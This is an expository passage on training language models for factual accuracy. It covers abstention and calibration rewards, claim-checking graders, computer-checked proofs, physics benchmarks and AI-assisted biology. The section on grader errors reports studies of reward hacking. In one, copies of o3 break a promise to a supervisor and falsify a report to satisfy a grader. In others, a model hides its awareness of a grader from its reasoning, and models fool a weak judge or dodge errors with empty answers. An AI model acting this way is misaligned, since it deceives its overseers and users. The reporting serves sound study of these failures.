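Here k is the share of the training set made up of familiar facts that the model has learned, and u is the same for unfamiliar facts. If the set is half familiar and half unfamiliar, learning only the familiar half gives about 40.6%, and learning everything gives 36.4%. Stopping early or leaving out the unfamiliar facts avoided most of the harm. One possible cause is that the new answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence of this effect.

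### Making room for "I don't know"

A reward that only separates right answers from wrong ones encourages guessing, as accuracy scores do. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose a model responds to a question twice, once with "I don't know" and once with a wrong answer. Under right-or-wrong scoring, both responses get −1, so training makes neither more likely. Under the three-level reward, they get 0 and −1, so abstaining scores above the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. If the model instead gives two right answers and abstains once, the average is 0.67, so abstaining scores below it and becomes less likely. The three-level reward therefore trains the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

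Wei and colleagues trained several models on one set of questions, then tested them on that set's test questions and on three other tests. The table shows the averages per 100 questions for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

| Condition | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Closed-book | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
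| Closed-book | Three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With retrieved documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With retrieved documents | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With retrieved documents | Three-level reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

In the closed-book tests, the right-or-wrong reward added about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the model stopped abstaining. Guessing could explain much of that gain in accuracy. It might also explain some of the gains that Yang and colleagues attribute to recall, since their reward also gave no credit for abstaining. The three-level reward removed one right answer and about 33 wrong ones, because the model had learned to abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

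The reward for abstaining sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If that reward is a and the chance of being right is p, answering earns a higher reward on average than abstaining when 2p − 1 > a. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a in tests with retrieved documents. The last column of the table uses a stricter rule that subtracts 3 points for a wrong answer instead of 1.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score with 3-point penalty |
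|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero for abstaining, which gives the highest net score, but the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best under the stricter rule.

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but this can make a model less likely to abstain elsewhere. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, then tested them on questions that nobody could answer, such as problems missing a key number. On one set of these questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% before training and 8% afterward.

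Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the figure to 85%. It also raised refusals of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from 9% to 99%. The model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition. None of the tests included answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test. The 99% therefore does not show that the model could tell which factual questions it was able to answer.

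### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, but a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

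If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 90% earns 0.27, so exaggerating lowers the expected reward. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the answer most likely to be right also earns the most. Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with accurate confidence. The model would do better to give an answer certain to be wrong and state 0%, which would earn zero.

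Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text, which sometimes lacked the evidence needed to answer. The new reward gave about the same accuracy as right-or-wrong scoring (62.1% and 63.0%) but a calibration error of 3 points instead of 37. On six tests unlike the training questions, including SimpleQA, right-or-wrong training raised the average calibration error from 40 points to 46, while the new reward lowered it to 21. Someone who relied on the model's stated confidence for questions unlike those it was trained on could still be badly misled.

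### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single right answer, so it can't be graded against an answer key. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a language model split each answer into claims and check them against Google search results. They cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made it fast enough to use during training.

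Rewarding only the share of supported claims invites evasion, because one safe sentence can score as well as fifty careful ones. Adding a reward for detail doesn't solve the problem. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three parts:

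F / (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the importance of detail, and μ sets the importance of the judge's preference. Suppose the answer about immigration law has 18 supported claims out of 19, which gives 18/20 = 0.90, and an answer about Wildes himself has 17 out of 19, which gives 17/20 = 0.85. If λ is 0, μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers only the second answer, the second answer scores higher, with 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95.

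The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, averaged over six tests.

| What the reward covered | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

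The reward for support and detail led to the highest scores for factual accuracy but the least useful answers. Adding the judge's preference lowered accuracy by a few points but kept the answers relevant. Another method, fine-tuning on the best-supported of ten answers, made answers less detailed, reducing the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes models that avoided errors by giving very short or uninformative answers, and a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

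Other designs calculate the reward differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares Chen and colleagues' reward with an all-or-nothing one. If 19 of 20 claims pass, the first part of Chen and colleagues' formula gives 19/21 = 0.90, whereas the all-or-nothing reward gives zero. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by rewarding a model for covering facts that the original model had already stated correctly. This uses fewer resources, but it cannot reward the model for facts it couldn't already state.

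All of Chen and colleagues' figures come from automatic checks that no human confirmed. A claim passes if the search results support it, so the model can be rewarded for a falsehood that many websites repeat.

### When the grader is wrong

Random grading errors slow training but don't reverse it. If a grader misjudges 10% of answers at random, a right answer still earns credit 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Consistent errors are worse because they reward the same wrong answer every time. If the answer key contains a popular misconception, training makes the true answer less probable.

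A grader that is too strict can make this training much less effective. When Yang and colleagues required answers to match the reference answer word for word, the gains on the Google questions shrank from 13–16 points to 1–4. In a similar test by Wei and colleagues, a simple rule-based grader led the model to abstain on about 96% of questions and answer almost none correctly. The grader probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made abstaining the safest choice.

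Graders that are too lenient cause a different problem. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to write wrong solutions that a weak judge accepted. Human graders similarly tend to favor answers that agree with them. Mytsyk and colleagues note that this bias has the strongest effect in personal advice and political questions, where users also find answers hardest to check.

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards. As long as the grader is right, such a model gives the same answers as one that aims at the truth, so test scores cannot distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy from each stage on invented documents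 describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy from each stage on documents that swapped the two preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
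|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents' claims about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late in training. There was a similar change in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, copies of the model from later in training sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between users and developers changed much less. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and the promise test, but mixed on two other main tests.

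The method is imperfect. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The experiments also involved programming and promises rather than factual questions, and safety training might have changed how the finished o3 behaved.

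A model may try to please a grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, whose internal states showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned grading.

Whether a model has learned to weigh evidence or to predict a grader's verdict matters most for facts that no grader can check, such as whether Plato or Xenophon gave the more accurate version of Socrates' speech. Developers can only reward right answers to other questions and hope that the habit carries over. A model that has learned to weigh evidence may do so here too, but one that has learned to predict verdicts may give whatever kind of answer graders have tended to accept, such as a confident one with plenty of detail. Both models could score equally well on every question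 that has an answer key.

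## Testing claims by proof, computation and experiment

A model can learn to write whatever its grader tends to accept, but confident writing can't change a physical measurement, such as a thermometer reading. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

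### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained only on human text has no ground truth, meaning no independent result to check its claims against. Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts the next token in a text. If the text wrongly says that Alan Turing died in Warrington, the model scores better for predicting "Warrington" than for predicting "Wilmslow", the correct town.

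An agent that acts can find out that it was wrong, even when nobody knew the right answer beforehand. Suppose it predicts that a small bridge will hold ten kilograms, builds it, and sees it collapse at six. The collapse refutes the prediction even if textbooks supported it, and the agent can use the size of the error to improve its next design.

According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a sympathetic response, summarizes the claim as saying that nobody can count on a system to find out anything new if it has only learned to repeat what people know. Both statements are about discovery, whereas a reference work reports what somebody has already found, so the argument is relevant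 to it mainly where the written record is wrong or incomplete.

The best reply is that text records the results of other people's tests. People write down a table of wind-tunnel measurements, but the behavior of the air determined its numbers. A model is penalized in training for predicting the table badly, so the measurements indirectly correct its errors. People depend on such records too, since hardly anyone has measured the speed of light. In Krestnikov's experiments, large enough models trained only on text came to favor correct solutions over scattered mistakes.

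The published record can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. The Wright brothers built their wind tunnel because their gliders produced less lift than the published figures predicted, and they needed new measurements to find out why. Failed experiments often go unpublished, so the record is also a biased sample of what people have tried.

Learning from experience also has weaknesses. A collapsed bridge shows that the design failed, but not which assumption was wrong. People must also choose what to measure and reward, and a model may learn to satisfy the measurement instead of its purpose. Developers already train most leading models on more than human text, by rewarding them for correct mathematics and working programs. How far this approach can extend is still disputed and depends on the kind of claim.

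| Kind of claim | What can settle it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A program checks every step of a formal proof | The formal statement may differ from the one people had in mind |
| A calculation | Somebody repeats it, preferably by another method | Both people may make the same mistake or read the question differently |
| A laboratory result | Other laboratories repeat the experiment | Measurements are noisy and may test only part of the claim |
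| A historical date | Usually only surviving documents and objects | The documents may be lost, wrong or copied from one another |

### A computer-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Its core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a Lean version of the proof of what mathematicians call the enormous theorem. The theorem concerns groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. It is called enormous because the original proof fills about 15,000 pages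 in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a fault in a published argument for the theorem and used a different argument. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

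A model trained on the published literature would have had little chance of finding this fault by judging which sources to trust, because the reputable ones contained the faulty argument. In a vote, most models would probably have endorsed the argument. Checking the proof in Lean exposed the fault because a proof with a gap fails the check, no matter how eminent its author.

Nobody can read 43.1 million lines, nearly 2,900 for every page of the original. Readers instead have to trust the kernel and check that the final statement and its definitions mean what they think. Suppose someone asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code defines "prime" so loosely that every whole number counts. Lean will then accept a one-line proof that establishes nothing about real primes.

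The kernel can also have faults. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug that affected Lean's guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. The blog describes a successful check as an important signal but recommends further tests when AI wrote the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena noted in November that nobody had yet run these tests on them systematically. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

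Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, an AI system is given a theorem's statement, already translated correctly into Lean, and has to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text faithfully, including its arguments. Success at the first task does not show that the original written proof was right, because the system may have changed the argument so that Lean would accept it. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof it accompanies.

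This objection affects the explanation more than the theorem. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is established even if the accompanying written argument is faulty. A reader can therefore rely on the check when asking a model whether the theorem is true, but nobody may have checked the model's explanation of why.

### A calculation

Physicists rarely write their calculations in Lean. They usually trust a number when someone else has worked it out and got the same one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One adapted a published calculation from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one, which took an author of the original paper about a day. The researchers converted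 the answers into numbers that would be hard to guess, then gave each model one attempt with web search and one without. The models could write and run programs in both attempts.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

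Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that required finding an equation to produce a given curve. No model solved it, and the intended solution involved a play on the question's wording.

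If nobody had rechecked the answer key, the experts' mistakes would have been counted as the model's. Other physics tests seem to have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations and models close to the top score.

However, checking an answer key only where a model disagrees with it misses mistakes that the model shares with the expert who wrote the key. Such checks can raise the model's score but never lower it. A second expert who worked each problem without seeing either answer would catch more of these shared mistakes.

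The results without web search also provide some evidence about parametric knowledge. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from research papers, and the researchers usually did not supply them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Such calculations test recall indirectly, because a misremembered formula usually gives a wrong number.

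Search sometimes made answers worse. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of those given in the question. It did not make that mistake without search. On the problem adapted from five dimensions to four, Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

### A laboratory result

Finding a gene in a database does not establish what the gene does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced such a find in September. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. It includes a row of repeated DNA sequences, and RNA copied from that row guides proteins to their targets.

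*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Without human input, 949 agent sessions worked through a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters in 21.5 hours. They scored 3,564 candidate families and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria and found a row of evenly spaced repeats. The scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

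The claims about ART have very different support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A row of repeats lies beside the enzyme's gene | Visible in the DNA sequence |
| The virus produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats | Laboratory tests, and published data on infected bacteria |
| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on those RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system does a particular job for the virus | Unknown |

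In the published infection data, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues take this as a sign that a set of different RNAs directs the enzyme. The hypothesis is reasonable, but abundance alone does not show what the RNAs do. The summary on Anthropic's page, revised on October 28, 2026, still described the function as unknown.

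Researchers also dispute who found the system first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers who dispute Anthropic's announcement say they had studied the same structures since 2022. Further experiments may show what ART does, but they can't settle this dispute, which depends on dated notes, messages and records of what the model had seen.

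Laboratory tests are also slow. Experts used to take days or weeks to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and testing the designs still takes weeks. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes using two Claude models to design such proteins for 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and found at least one working design for each of 14 targets. When the models designed for all 15 targets in one session, only 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of the other's worked, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. At 26.7%, a laboratory would have to test about ten designs for a 95% chance of finding one that worked, if each succeeded or failed independently. The designs were therefore worth testing, but anyone who assumed that a particular untested design worked would usually have been wrong.

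One positive result may not be enough either. Suppose that 10% of the hypotheses a laboratory tests are true, and that its test detects 80% of the true ones but also gives a positive result for 5% of the false ones. After one positive result, the chance that a hypothesis is true is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%.

A second, independent positive result raises the probability to 97%. If both results come from the same contaminated sample, the second adds almost no evidence.

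### Dates and other archival facts

Most facts that people look up are even harder to test. No experiment could establish a person's birth date, university or employer. Somebody wrote these facts down at the time, and later readers depend on that record.

Physical evidence occasionally helps. Astronomers can calculate when an eclipse was visible from a given city, which may date a battle that a chronicle places on the same day. Radiocarbon dating can show that a manuscript is centuries younger than its supposed author. These methods work only where an event left suitable evidence, and radiocarbon usually gives a range of years rather than an exact date. They can expose a forgery more easily than they can show which of two honest witnesses remembered a speech correctly.

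### Giving a nineteenth-century model new results

GPT-1900 is a model with 3.29 billion weights, trained on old books and other texts. Its developer, who publishes as mhla, then rewarded it for reasoning about experimental results that the physics of 1900 could not explain. Talkie and the 1913 model had shown only what a model outputs after training on old text.

The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes four stages:

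1. **Pretraining** on 22 billion tokens, which the card describes as text from before 1900.
2. **Further pretraining** on physics texts.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning** on physics.
4. **Reinforcement learning** on contradictions between nineteenth-century physics and experimental results.

One of these contradictions is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Light below a certain frequency frees no electrons, however bright it is, but if light were simply a wave, a bright enough beam of any frequency should eventually free some. Albert Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. The other examples on the card are the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay. In each case, the model has to work out why its physics fails.

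This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test. The card describes it as an earlier milestone and recommends a later version, v11, as the best. The score is hard to interpret because the card does not define the scale, identify the grader or give the model's score before reinforcement learning. The developer also chose the version from training step 385 because it scored highest on the test, and this kind of selection tends to overstate how well a model would do on new problems.

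Leakage is a more serious problem. In the card for another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, mhla acknowledges that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". That base was also trained on 22 billion tokens, so it is probably the one behind the 0.58. Even a little modern text could matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already gives occasionally. If a leaked passage led the model to mention packets of light in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one such answer in 100 attempts would be 63%. Rewarding that answer could then make it common, and the model would appear to have discovered an idea it had recalled from the leaked text.

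The developer has since built a separate series from a base trained only on pre-1900 text, with physics texts filtered for anachronisms. Scores from that series before and after the rewards would be much better evidence. Graders would also need to judge the reasoning without giving credit merely for modern vocabulary.

Even a clean success would not quite be what Silver and Sutton have in mind. GPT-1900 read descriptions of physicists' results rather than choosing or running experiments itself, and its rewards came from a grader that presumably had some access to later physics. A success would instead support the reply that text records other people's trials, by showing that a model can use that record to move beyond the theory it was trained on.

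### Getting a result into the weights

A proof or experiment that settles a question doesn't change the weights of models already trained. A model that learned the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem will keep repeating it until a developer trains the model again. Even then, the training text may include decades of articles that contain the old argument, and these can outweigh the correction. The correction must also appear in enough different wordings for the model to recall it, which errata lists seldom provide. Some corrections hardly reach the training text at all, as Gracia found with EU laws.

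Developers can fine-tune a model on new results, but models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, and training on them can make a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. A model with the right tools can instead run a calculation, check a proof or search for the latest result when someone asks a question. This can correct the answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may repeat the old mistake the next time it answers without tools.
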